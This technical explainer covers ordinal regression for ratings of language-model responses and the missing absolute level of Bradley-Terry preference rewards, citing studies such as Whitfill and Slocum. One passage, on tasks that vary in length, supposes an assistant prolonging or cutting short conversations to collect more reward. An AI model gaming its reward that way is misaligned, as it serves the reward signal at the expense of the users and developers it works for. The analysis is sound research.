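In ordered logit, the odds that a label is in category $k$ or lower are $e^{\zeta_k - s}$. If one response scores a point more than another, its odds of being labeled $k$ or lower are smaller by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, for every $k$. Peter McCullagh (1980), in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data*, called this the *proportional odds* model. He recommended it and a related model, proportional hazards, because they are simple to interpret. Neither requires the analyst to assign numbers to the categories.

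The assumption is restrictive. Suppose 10% of system X's responses are bad, 60% are normal and 30% are good. If X has a score of 0, the cut points are −2.20 and 0.85, the logarithms of the odds 10:90 and 70:30. A system with a score of 1 must then have 4% bad, 42% normal and 54% good responses. The model cannot describe a system with 54% good and 15% bad responses unless the cut points or the noise change.

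The assumption could fail for a cautious system. One that hedges every claim, for example, might produce 2% bad, 80% normal and 18% good responses. Compared with X, its log-odds of avoiding a bad label are 1.7 higher, but its log-odds of a good label are 0.7 lower. A single score would put the difference somewhere between these two numbers and describe neither accurately. Whether the cautious system is better depends on how much harm a bad response does.

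In Bürkner and Vuorre's data, the odds of giving the most favourable answer were 2.07 times as high for people with liberal religious beliefs as for moderates. The odds ratio was 1.39 at the middle cut point and 1.17 at the lowest. The proportional odds assumption is that all three ratios are equal in the population. Some of the difference could be chance, but anyone with a table of ratings can easily check the assumption by comparing the odds ratios at each cut point. *Ordinal regression models*, a set of conference slides from 2008, warns that the assumption often doesn't hold, and *Order Matters* criticises political scientists for almost never testing it.

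Letting a feature have a different effect at each cut point is the obvious fix, but it can produce negative probabilities. Suppose the probability of a label above bad is $\sigma(x + 1)$ and the probability of a label above normal is $\sigma(2x - 1)$, where $x$ measures how detailed the response is. At $x = 3$ these are 0.982 and 0.993, so the probability of normal is −0.011. It is safer to keep one score and let the spread of the noise differ between groups. This suits a system whose quality is erratic, because a wider spread means more bad labels and more good ones.

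### Adjacent categories and successive stages

Two other models use different comparisons between categories. A *continuation-ratio* model, which Bürkner and Vuorre call sequential, treats the label as the result of successive tests. The first test is whether the response is better than bad. If it passes, a second test decides between normal and good:

$$P(\text{label} = k \mid \text{label} \ge k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

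This fits the definitions suggested earlier for factual questions, where a rater could first look for a misleading error and then check whether anything is missing. Accuracy and completeness are different qualities, so each test can have its own score, and the probabilities still can't become negative. The cut points belong to different tests, so they don't need to be in increasing order.

An *adjacent-category* model compares each category only with its neighbour:

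$$\log\frac{P(\text{label} = k+1)}{P(\text{label} = k)} = s - \zeta_k$$

Bürkner and Vuorre find it hard to think of a natural process that would produce ratings in this way, and recommend the model mainly for its mathematical convenience. It lets a feature have different effects at different steps. When they fitted such a model to the stem-cell data, religious liberals differed clearly from moderates only in preferring "definitely" to "probably". Katoch and colleagues recommend another model of this type, the many-facet Rasch model, for language model leaderboards. It subtracts the item's difficulty and the rater's severity from the language model's ability, and doesn't assume equally spaced cut points.

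With a score of 0.5 and cut points at −1 and 1, the three models give these probabilities:

| Model | What each cut point separates | Bad | Normal | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | This category and all lower ones from all higher ones | 0.182 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Continuation-ratio | This category from all higher ones | 0.182 | 0.509 | 0.309 |
| Adjacent-category | This category from the next one up | 0.122 | 0.547 | 0.331 |

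A cut point means something different in each model, so the probabilities differ and a cut point from one model can't be used in another. For a scale such as "how helpful is this response?", the cumulative model is the natural first choice because raters presumably have one overall impression and divide it into categories.

### Immediate-threshold and all-threshold losses

A model can also learn cut points without starting from a probability for each label. *Loss Functions for Preference Levels* (Rennie and Srebro, 2005) compares two losses that penalise a score when it is on the wrong side of a cut point. Both use a penalty function $g$, such as $g(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$, which is small when $z$ is well above 0 and grows steadily as $z$ falls below it.

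The *immediate-threshold loss* considers only the two cut points on either side of the correct category:

$$L_{\text{IT}} = g(s - \zeta_{y-1}) + g(\zeta_y - s)$$

The *all-threshold loss* adds a penalty for every cut point on the scale:

$$L_{\text{AT}} = \sum_{l < y} g(s - \zeta_l) + \sum_{l \ge y} g(\zeta_l - s)$$

Suppose a response's correct label is good and the cut points are again −1 and 1. If the response scores 0, in the middle of the normal range, the immediate-threshold loss is 1.31 and the all-threshold loss is 1.63. If it scores −3, well into the bad range, the losses are 4.02 and 6.15. The all-threshold loss rises faster because the score is now on the wrong side of both cut points.

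Rennie and Srebro tested the losses on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from one to five stars. The all-threshold loss gave the smallest average error in stars, and its advantage over the immediate-threshold loss and unordered classification was far too large to be chance. Its advantage in predicting the exact rating was much less certain (p = 0.14), as one would expect from a loss that mainly discourages large mistakes.

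With the logistic penalty, each term of the all-threshold loss is the logistic regression loss for a yes-or-no question, such as "is this response better than bad?", and all the questions share one score. If the cumulative link model is correct and data are plentiful, minimising this loss should give the same scores and cut points as minimising the negative log-likelihood. The results can differ when the model is wrong, because the all-threshold loss puts more weight on predictions far from the true category.

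### Treating labels as numbers

The simplest alternative to ordinal regression is to code the labels 1, 2 and 3 and use least squares, which predicts the average code. Liddell and Kruschke explain how this can mislead when two groups differ in both the average and the spread of quality. In the following example, the perceived quality of each system's responses is normally distributed, and the cut points are −1 and 1.

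| System | Mean latent quality | Standard deviation | Bad | Normal | Good | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 1 | 4% | 54% | 42% | 2.38 |
| Y | 1.2 | 3 | 23% | 24% | 53% | 2.29 |

Y has the higher mean latent quality but the lower mean rating. Its best responses are far above the cut point for "good", but they get the same 3 as responses that barely pass it. Liddell and Kruschke add that an analyst cannot reliably detect such a reversal from the numerical analysis alone. An ordered probit recovers the two means in the table only if it allows each system its own spread.

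An important objection to calling the mean rating wrong here is that comparing latent means in ordered models runs into similar problems. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* describes a critique in which the economists Bond and Lang found this. Suppose we replace every latent quality $u$ in the example with $-e^{-u}$ and transform the cut points in the same way. The order of the responses and their labels stay the same, but the mean is now −0.74 for X and −27.1 for Y. X is now well ahead because the new scale stretches the low end, where Y has many more responses.

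The labels fit both scales equally well, and Y comes out ahead only if we assume that quality is normally distributed on the first scale. Ordinal regression therefore doesn't recover the true distances between responses, although it replaces the arbitrary assumption of equal steps with one about the shape of the noise. Comparing medians is safer, since Y's median is higher on both scales. But a developer who cares about rare but very bad responses would do better to compare the shares of bad responses, 4% and 23%, directly.

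Ordinal models can also detect differences with fewer ratings. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, used six sets of human ratings of generated text to simulate experiments comparing two systems. They varied the number of texts, the number of ratings per text and the true difference between the systems. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a real difference than the corresponding linear model, and was about as sensitive with 50 texts as the linear model was with 100. However, they generated the simulated ratings from ordered probit models, which gives the ordinal method an advantage it may not have with real raters.

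Few researchers use these models. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found 10 analyses that used a cumulative link model, compared with hundreds that used tests of differences between groups. Some of those tests convert the data to ranks, but that doesn't always make them suitable for ordinal labels. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the papers used 61 times, subtracts one rating from another and then ranks the differences, so it treats a change from 1 to 2 as equal to a change from 4 to 5.

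### Treating labels as unordered classes

A developer can avoid assumptions about distance altogether by training a classifier that treats bad, normal and good like cat, dog and horse. The usual loss for this, *cross-entropy*, depends only on the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose a response is good, and two classifiers make these predictions:

| Classifier | Bad | Normal | Good | Cross-entropy | Squared earth mover's distance |
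|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.61 |

Cross-entropy gives predictions A and B the same loss on a good response, even though A's most likely label is normal and B's is bad. If the product hides bad responses, only B's mistake would hide this good one.

The *squared earth mover's distance* in the last column is a loss that takes account of order. At each cut point, it squares the difference between the predicted probability of a label at or below that point and the correct value of 0 or 1, then adds up the squares. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) uses it to train a model that rates advertisements in chatbot answers from 1 to 5. The loss accounts for order by counting every step of the scale equally, which assumes that adjacent labels are all the same distance apart.

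Treating ratings as unordered classes also wastes information in small samples. Suppose three raters give a response 3 out of 5 and three others give it 5. A method that counts each class separately estimates that nobody would give it a 4. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) uses an ordered probit for ratings partly because a rating of 5 then also makes a 4 more probable. The method is meant for evaluations that stop as soon as they have enough data, so each rating matters.

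An unordered classifier also has more weights to learn. If a language model summarises a response in 4,096 numbers, a classifier with five categories needs about 16,400 weights to turn them into probabilities, while a cumulative link model needs 4,096 weights and four cut points. The extra weights let the classifier represent a response that half the raters call good and half call bad. A cumulative model with fixed cut points can't, because any score that makes both good and bad likely also makes normal likely.

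### Neural networks that keep the order

Early neural networks for ordinal labels turned a scale with $K$ categories into $K - 1$ yes-or-no questions. With three categories, one output estimates the probability that the response is better than bad, and another estimates the probability that it is better than normal. If each output has its own weights, the second probability can exceed the first, which makes the probability of normal negative, like the −0.011 above.

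Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, remove the contradiction with a method called CORAL. All the outputs share the same weights and differ only in a constant $b_k$:

$$P(\text{label} > k) = \sigma(s + b_k)$$

Setting $b_k = -\zeta_k$ turns this into the cumulative link model, and CORAL's standard loss is the all-threshold loss with the logistic penalty. Cao and colleagues prove that the constants are in the right order at the minimum of the loss, even though training doesn't constrain their order. If two neighbouring constants were in the wrong order, setting one equal to the other would reduce the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues instead guarantee the order throughout training. They learn the first cut point directly and obtain each later one by adding an exponential, which is always positive, to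 the previous one.

CORAL reduced errors in estimating people's ages from photographs, compared with a network that had separate weights for each question. But it brings back the proportional odds assumption, since a feature of the input must have the same effect at every cut point. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) proposes a more flexible method, CORN, which gives each question its own weights but trains those weights only on examples that passed the previous question. The network learns to separate normal from good using only responses that were better than bad. It then multiplies the probabilities, so the chance of passing two questions can't exceed the chance of passing the first. CORN is in effect a continuation-ratio model with a neural network. The later questions have fewer training examples, which is a disadvantage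 if most responses are bad.

*Soft ordinal labels* keep an ordinary classifier but change the targets it learns from. Instead of giving 100% to good, the target might give 67% to good, 24% to normal and 9% to bad, with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step away from the correct category. With these targets, the cross-entropy in the earlier example is 0.99 for classifier A and 1.24 for B, so B now has the higher loss. *Improving Regression Performance with Distributional Losses* (Imani and White, 2018) found that a related method improved the prediction of ordinary numerical quantities, but it did not specifically study ordinal labels.

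The designer of soft labels has to choose how quickly the weights shrink, which is another assumption about distance. Soft labels can also distort the probabilities. If every rater would call a response good, a classifier trained on the targets above should still learn to give good a probability of only 67%. A product that shows a response only when that probability is at least 90% would withhold it. Using the proportion of raters who chose each label as the target avoids this problem but requires several ratings per response.

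### Ordinal models for ratings of language model output

Researchers have begun to analyse ratings of language model output with cumulative link models. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) uses ordered logit to analyse response quality because its quality scores are ordinal whole numbers. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) applies the three-category version to prompts instead of responses, to study which query features are associated with a higher risk level. Predicted risk was higher for vague queries and queries with complex clauses, and lower for queries with a clear intention.

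*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) allows a direct comparison between ordinal regression and least squares. People rated how well short labels described concepts inside a language model, using ordered ratings with no fixed distance between them. A language model wrote some of the labels and people wrote the others. A cumulative link model estimated that the machine-written labels had 2.38 times the odds of a higher rating (95% credible interval 1.23 to 4.01). Of the machine-written labels, 79% received one of the top two ratings, compared with 63% of the human-written ones, which gives a similar odds ratio of 2.2. A model that treated the ratings as numbers also favoured the machine-written labels, by 0.47 points. When a difference is this large, the choice of method often doesn't change which labels are rated higher.

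An ordinal model can't undo assumptions the analyst made before fitting it. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compares language models' answers with therapists' answers. It subtracts the rating of the therapist's answer from the rating of the language model's answer and treats the difference, from −4 to 4, as an ordinal label. The ordinal model doesn't assume that a difference of 2 is twice a difference of 1, but the subtraction has already put a pair rated 5 and 4 in the same category as a pair rated 2 and 1. Fitting the original ratings, with a term for who wrote the answer, would avoid this.

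Ordinal regression can also translate an LLM judge's ratings into predictions of human ones. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) start with the probability the judge assigns to each rating. They find the latent scores and cut points that best reproduce those probabilities, with the first cut point fixed at 0. Then they fit a second ordered logit that predicts human ratings from the judge's latent scores. People and judges have separate cut points, so the method can correct a judge that gives a 4 where people would give a 3.

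Maia Polo and colleagues tested this with six judges on BiGGen-Bench, fitting the model to between 20 and 320 human ratings. The corrected predictions matched people's ratings on new prompts better than the judges' own probabilities did. A version that ignored the order of the ratings performed about as well as the ordinal one. Maia Polo and colleagues still recommend the ordinal version in most cases because it has fewer parameters and is easier to interpret.

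Maia Polo and colleagues also used the latent scores to look for systematic differences between LLM judges and people. At the same level of human approval, all six judges gave lower scores to longer responses, whereas earlier research found that LLM judges favour long answers. They attribute the difference to their method, which compares individual responses, while the earlier work compared whole systems. Their data are observational, so something correlated with length could also be responsible for the lower scores.

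## Why preferences do not fix an absolute level

In preference data, raters compare a response only with another response to the same prompt. A reward model can therefore fit every preference in its training data and still score a dangerous answer to one prompt above an excellent answer to another. When raters instead judge each response against a standard, ordinal regression can place it relative to their cut points.

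### The invariance proof

Let $r(x, y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Choose any number $c(x)$ for each prompt and add it to the scores of all responses to that prompt, so that $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)$. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

$$r'(x, A) - r'(x, B) = \big[r(x, A) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, B) + c(x)\big] = r(x, A) - r(x, B)$$

The Bradley-Terry probability and the training loss depend only on this difference, so they are the same for both sets of scores. The share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, which is what most reward model benchmarks measure, is also the same.

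Suppose a reward model gives scores of 2 and 1 to two answers about a drug dose, and −5 and −6 to two limericks. The scores in each pair differ by 1, so the predicted probability that a rater chooses the higher-scoring response is 0.73 in both cases. If we subtract 7 from the scores for the first prompt and add 7 to those for the second, the two pairs swap scores, and the model fits the data exactly as well as before. The preferences therefore contain no evidence about whether either pair is good or bad.

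Collecting more preferences of the same kind doesn't help. With unlimited data, a developer would know the exact probability for every pair of responses to a prompt, and therefore every difference in score. Suppose $r$ and $r'$ agree on all those differences, and let $y_0$ be any one response to the prompt. Then $r'(x, y) - r'(x, y_0) = r(x, y) - r(x, y_0)$, which rearranges to

$$r'(x, y) - r(x, y) = r'(x, y_0) - r(x, y_0)$$

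The right-hand side is the same for every $y$, so the two sets of scores differ by one constant per prompt. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, preferences determine the scores except for that constant.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the differences between these constants. If raters also compared the limericks with the medical answers, shifting the scores of only one pair would change the fit. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) develops a theory that allows such comparisons and shows that the estimated rewards converge to the true ones up to an additive constant. Adding 100 to every score would still leave all the probabilities unchanged, so although the scores would be comparable between prompts, they wouldn't show which responses are good.

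### Where a trained model's level comes from

If the data don't determine the level of a network's scores, the network's design and training do. *Reward Auditor* (2025) writes the score as $W \cdot h$, where $h$ is the language model's final internal state and $W$ is the learned weights of the linear layer that produces the score. Some networks also add a constant $b$, called a bias. It raises the scores of the chosen and rejected responses equally, so changing it doesn't affect the loss. Training therefore leaves $b$ at its initial value, unless the developer also penalises large weights, which pulls $b$ towards 0. Without such a penalty, starting $b$ at 3 instead of 0 makes every final score 3 points higher.

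Without a bias, the level comes from $W \cdot h$, and $W$ is the same for every prompt. Suppose one of the numbers in $h$ measures how detailed a response is, and raters usually prefer the more detailed of two responses. Training then gives this number a positive weight, say 1. If two medical answers have detail values of 5 and 4 and two limericks have 2 and 1, the medical answers score 3 points higher on average, even though no rater compared a medical answer with a limerick. This happens because detail varies between prompts as well as between responses to the same prompt.

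Levels that arise in this way can still carry information. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that the average reward for a prompt is surprisingly predictable, and suggests two reasons. Training sets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, which may lead the network to use a single scale for all of them. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low rewards whatever the prompt.

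Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much of the variance in reward models' scores lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a public set of rated responses, the figure was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings, so most of the models' variation between prompts didn't match any variation in the human ratings. All 17 models tested also gave lower average scores for longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although the human ratings barely differed. Three of the six models were trained on ratings and three on preferences, and their results overlapped, so training on ratings doesn't guarantee a sensible level.

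On the older HelpSteer dataset, human ratings do differ between prompts, and the models' score levels were useful. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski kept the 30% of responses that each model scored highest. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the mean score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, which keeps the order within each prompt but removes much of the difference in level. Before the subtraction, the kept responses had a mean helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for random selection. The subtraction lowered the mean for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained on preferences lost at least 0.15 points each, so their levels were informative even though no preference had fixed them, but a developer can't count on this for a new kind of prompt.

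The free constant also causes trouble when a developer combines several reward models. One cautious method is to take the lowest score that any model gives. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 6 and 5, and another scores them at −3 and −1. The minimum is −3 for A and −1 for B, so B wins. If the second model's constant for this prompt were 20 points higher, its scores would be 17 and 19, the minima would be 6 and 5, and A would win. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that medians and minima are meaningless for this reason. They add a small penalty to the loss, proportional to

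$$\big(r(x, \text{chosen}) + r(x, \text{rejected})\big)^2$$

The penalty is lowest when the two scores in a pair add up to 0. It would move a pair scored 2 and 1 towards 0.5 and −0.5, and would do the same to a pair scored −5 and −6. This makes different reward models comparable, but the level is set by convention, so a pair of excellent answers ends up at the same level as a pair of dangerous ones.

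### The zero point and the unit

Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt moves their zero point, which preferences do not constrain because the gaps between scores stay the same. Multiplying the scores changes their unit. Preferences do constrain the unit, because larger gaps predict more one-sided preferences, but the unit reflects how much raters disagree rather than quality.

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from an assumption about this disagreement. Each rater perceives the true value of each response plus a personal bias, and chooses the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with spread $b$, then

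$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{b}\right)$$

As in ordinal regression, the data determine only the ratio of the scores to the noise, so reward models set the noise scale $b$ to 1 by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of several features. It requires the weights to add up to 1 and estimates $b$ instead of fixing it.

The assumed shape of the noise affects even the relative size of gaps between responses. If raters choose the better response 73.1% of the time in one pair and 99.9% in another, the second gap is 6.9 times the first under logistic noise, but 5.0 times under normally distributed noise. Few datasets contain enough repeated judgements of the same pair to show which assumption is more accurate.

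The more serious problem, as in the earlier example of the letter with a typo, is that agreement among raters is a poor measure of importance. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) contrasts correcting an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerously wrong medical advice. If 99 out of 100 raters choose the improved response in each case, the Bradley-Terry model gives both improvements the same gap of 4.6 points. If the medical error were subtle enough for a quarter of raters to miss, its gap would shrink to 1.1 points, although the advice would be just as dangerous.

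Raters' attention can also vary from pair to pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) writes the log-odds of choosing A over B as

$$\eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}(v_A - v_B)$$

Here $v$ is the value of a response, $\beta_{AB}$ measures how much attention raters pay to the difference in value between $A$ and $B$, and $\eta_{AB}$ is a default tendency to choose one of the two regardless of value. The paper proves that if the defaults can differ between pairs, any values can reproduce any choice probabilities. If there are no defaults but attention can vary, the values only have to agree with the majority's choice in each pair, so preferences determine the order of the values but not the distances between them.

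A fitted Bradley-Terry model can even get the order wrong in this situation. Suppose raters choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% of the time, and B over C 62% of the time, perhaps because C's flaw stands out next to B. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The model ranks B first, although a majority of raters prefer A in each of its two pairs.

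### Which uses the missing level affects

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) observe that when feedback fits many reward functions equally well, most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Whether this does harm depends on how the reward function is used. They propose considering every reward function that fits the data and choosing the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. If even that loss is too large, the developer needs more feedback.

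Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt doesn't depend on the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same constant $c(x)$ to each score doesn't change which response scores highest. Reinforcement learning on single responses doesn't depend on the level either, because the constant doesn't change which behaviour gets the highest reward.

**A common acceptance threshold** fails this test. With a threshold of 0, a product would show both medical answers in the earlier example and neither limerick. After the 7-point shift, it would show both limericks and neither medical answer, yet the preferences fit both versions equally well. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set thresholds that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer. The same thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2. The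 responses in HelpSteer2 come from other sources and may be better, which could explain some of the increase, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

Average scores are reliable for comparing systems that answer the same prompts, because each prompt's constant adds the same amount to every system's average. The comparison becomes unreliable when the prompts differ. If a company's average score rises from one month to the next, the responses may have improved, or users may have asked fewer long questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by giving five language models different mixes of prompts, in 20 arrangements. Depending on the reward model, the ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 arrangements.

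**Filtering a dataset** across prompts also depends on the constants, because raising one prompt's scores moves its responses into the selection and pushes others out. The subtraction in the HelpSteer experiment replaced 23% to 50% of the kept responses without changing the order within any prompt.

Ratings can supply the missing constants during training. Suppose a prompt has $n$ responses with scores $r_i$ and human ratings $h_i$, and let $e_i = r_i - h_i$ be the errors. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

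$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

The first part measures errors in the differences between responses, and adding $c(x)$ to the scores doesn't change it. The second part measures the error in the prompt's overall level. If the ratings are 4 and 3 and the scores are 2 and 1, the first part is 0 and the second is 4.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some reward models of 1.7 billion parameters with both parts of this loss and others with only the first part. The models trained without the level term ordered responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% compared with 75.3%). But when each model was used to select the top 30% of responses across 1,123 new prompts, the responses selected by the models without the level term had a mean rating 0.12 points lower. Giving each prompt the average rating of a different prompt as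 its target lowered the mean rating by about as much, 0.11 points. Choosing a model only by how well it ordered responses within prompts would therefore have meant choosing the worse one for filtering.

However, better selection may not lead to a better language model. In a small preliminary test, the researchers trained one language model on data filtered by the raw scores and another on data filtered by the scores after the subtraction. LLM judges preferred neither model, but the test was too weak to show that the two were equally good.

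#### Tasks that vary in length

Adding a constant to the reward for each step can also reverse the goal of a task with many steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent that learns a reward for each step from people's preferences between short segments of behaviour. The usual model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the rewards in each segment. If two segments have the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to both sums, so the preferences carry no information about it.

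Whole attempts at a task can differ in length, though. Suppose an agent on a grid gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. A direct route of 5 steps earns −5 and a detour of 50 steps earns −50, so the agent should go straight to the goal. Adding 2 to every reward changes these totals to 5 and 50. The best policy is now to avoid the goal for as long as possible, even though both reward functions fit the preferences equally well. If every attempt has to last the same number of steps, the constant adds the same amount to each total and the best policy doesn't change. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be partly why researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length.

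Training on preferences between single responses usually treats each response as one step, so the lack of a fixed absolute level causes no problem there. It could cause one for an assistant that receives a reward at every turn and can influence how long a conversation lasts. Such an assistant gets more total reward by prolonging the conversation if typical scores are positive, and by ending it early if they are negative.

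Knox and colleagues propose a different model of preferences, in which people judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. A constant that changes the best behaviour would then change people's preferences, so it would be detectable in the data. In a simulated delivery task, this model predicted people's preferences better than the sum of rewards did. The model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful in fields where they lack expertise.

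### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

A developer choosing between two language models often finds that each is better on some prompts. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only preferences between responses to the same prompt can always select the model the developer would prefer overall.

The proof uses only two prompts, a medical question and a request for a limerick. Suppose model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 writes the better limerick. Two developers agree on both judgements, but one prefers model 1 overall because they care more about medicine, while the other prefers model 2 because they care more about limericks. Since they agree on which responses are better, they produce identical datasets. An algorithm given only the dataset must make the same choice for both developers, which is wrong for one of them.

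Such trade-offs occur in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

The theorem assumes that each preference records only which response is better. If many raters judge the same pair and sometimes disagree, the Bradley-Terry model can use the proportion who choose each response to estimate how far apart the two responses are. Whitfill and Slocum reply that this proportion reflects how obvious an improvement is, as in the spelling example, and that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair. Their second point is weaker, because a reward model can learn proportions from similar pairs.

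#### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum address this problem by asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five raters gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. For a question about common data structures, replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a full explanation received a value of 6.34. Replacing a reasonable explanation of the term "nuclear family" with a more formal and informative one received 0.13. The raters said that naming an amount made each judgement take about 6% to 10% longer.

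The researchers then trained models to predict the amounts, by minimising the squared error

$$\big(r(x, \text{better}) - r(x, \text{worse}) - w\big)^2$$

where $w$ is the amount the rater named. On new pairs, the mean squared error was 56% lower than for a model trained with DPO on the preferences alone. This shows that the amounts contain consistent information that the preferences lack. It is a somewhat favourable test, though, because one model had trained on the quantity to be predicted and the other had not. Some of the gap could also come from the difference in units, since scores learned from choices are not in money.

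Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution. This evidence is less convincing because the logistic distribution in Sun and colleagues' derivation describes how raters differ about the same pair and doesn't restrict how improvements vary across pairs.

Three experiments tested whether training on the size of each improvement, as well as its direction, produces better language models than DPO, which uses only the direction.

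The simplest experiment used two models that differed on only three prompts, so that raters could also say which model they preferred overall. The method using amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the method using amounts favoured the preferred model 92% of the time and DPO did so 33% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100% because a rater could consider the models equally good. This experiment tests the theorem's claim most directly, because raters judged whole models.

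In the second experiment, a reward model acted as the rater and supplied the exact difference in reward for each pair. The language model trained on these differences got an average reward 50% higher than the one trained with DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than the DPO model did after 14,000. Exact differences are far better data than people can provide, so the benefit would probably be smaller with human raters.

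The third experiment used the real amounts and ordinary chatbot training:

| Test | DPO | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters' preferences | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with pairs weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods agreed with raters about equally often, but the one using amounts was designed to trade style for accuracy on the pairs that mattered more, and it did. On Arena-Hard, it won 55% more often, a gain of only 2.1 percentage points, and both models lost nearly every comparison.

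#### A unit without a zero

Willingness to pay provides a unit that preferences lack. An improvement worth $5 should matter five times as much as one worth $1, on any prompt. Raters did not have to pay the amounts they named, and some may name large sums more freely than others. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation, which assumes that all raters see the same spread of importance in the pairs they judge.

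The amounts still don't provide a zero point. Each one describes a difference between two responses to the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels in the squared error just as it does in the Bradley-Terry model. A rater might pay $5 to turn a dangerous answer into a merely poor one, or $5 to turn a good answer into an excellent one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions represent the same preferences over language models exactly when

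$$r_1(x, y) = a\, r_2(x, y) + b(x)$$

for some positive number $a$ and some constant $b(x)$ for each prompt. The unit $a$ is the same for all prompts, but the zero point is free for each one. This doesn't matter for their purpose, since every candidate model answers every prompt and $b(x)$ adds the same amount to each model's total. It does matter for deciding whether to show a response. Graded preferences, such as "slightly better", have the same limitation.

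### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue, contrary to Whitfill and Slocum, that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, because any increasing function of the true reward is highest for the same response as the true reward itself.

Sun and colleagues use this argument to justify a simpler way to train reward models. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a single response won its comparison, rather than fitting differences between scores, and use its log-odds of a win as the score. In tests with six language models and two datasets, they used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally chose better responses than Bradley-Terry models did, although Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the training labels were wrong.

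Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt changes the classifier's loss but not the Bradley-Terry loss. The classifier still doesn't learn whether the responses are good, because every comparison has one winner and one loser. If raters prefer the better of two medical answers 73% of the time, and the better of two limericks equally often, the ideal scores are 1 and −1 for both prompts. A score of 0 means an even chance of winning against the other responses to that prompt, however good or bad they are.

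The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. Sun and colleagues are right about choosing the best response to a single prompt, since that choice doesn't make responses to other prompts worse. Whitfill and Slocum are right about training or choosing one language model for many prompts, where better responses to one prompt can come with worse responses to another, so the sizes of the gain and the loss matter.

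Distances between scores can also matter within a single prompt if the result is uncertain. Knox and colleagues compare a safe action that earns 0 points with a gamble that has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9, even though the order of the three outcomes is the same in both cases. A developer faces a similar choice between a language model that always gives adequate answers and one that gives either brilliant or terrible ones.

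Sun and colleagues' formal condition requires the score to put any two responses in the right order, even if they answer different prompts, which is more than picking the best response requires. A score that met this condition would also be almost enough for setting an acceptance threshold. Every response above the threshold would be better than every response below it, and the developer would only have to find the score at which responses become acceptable.

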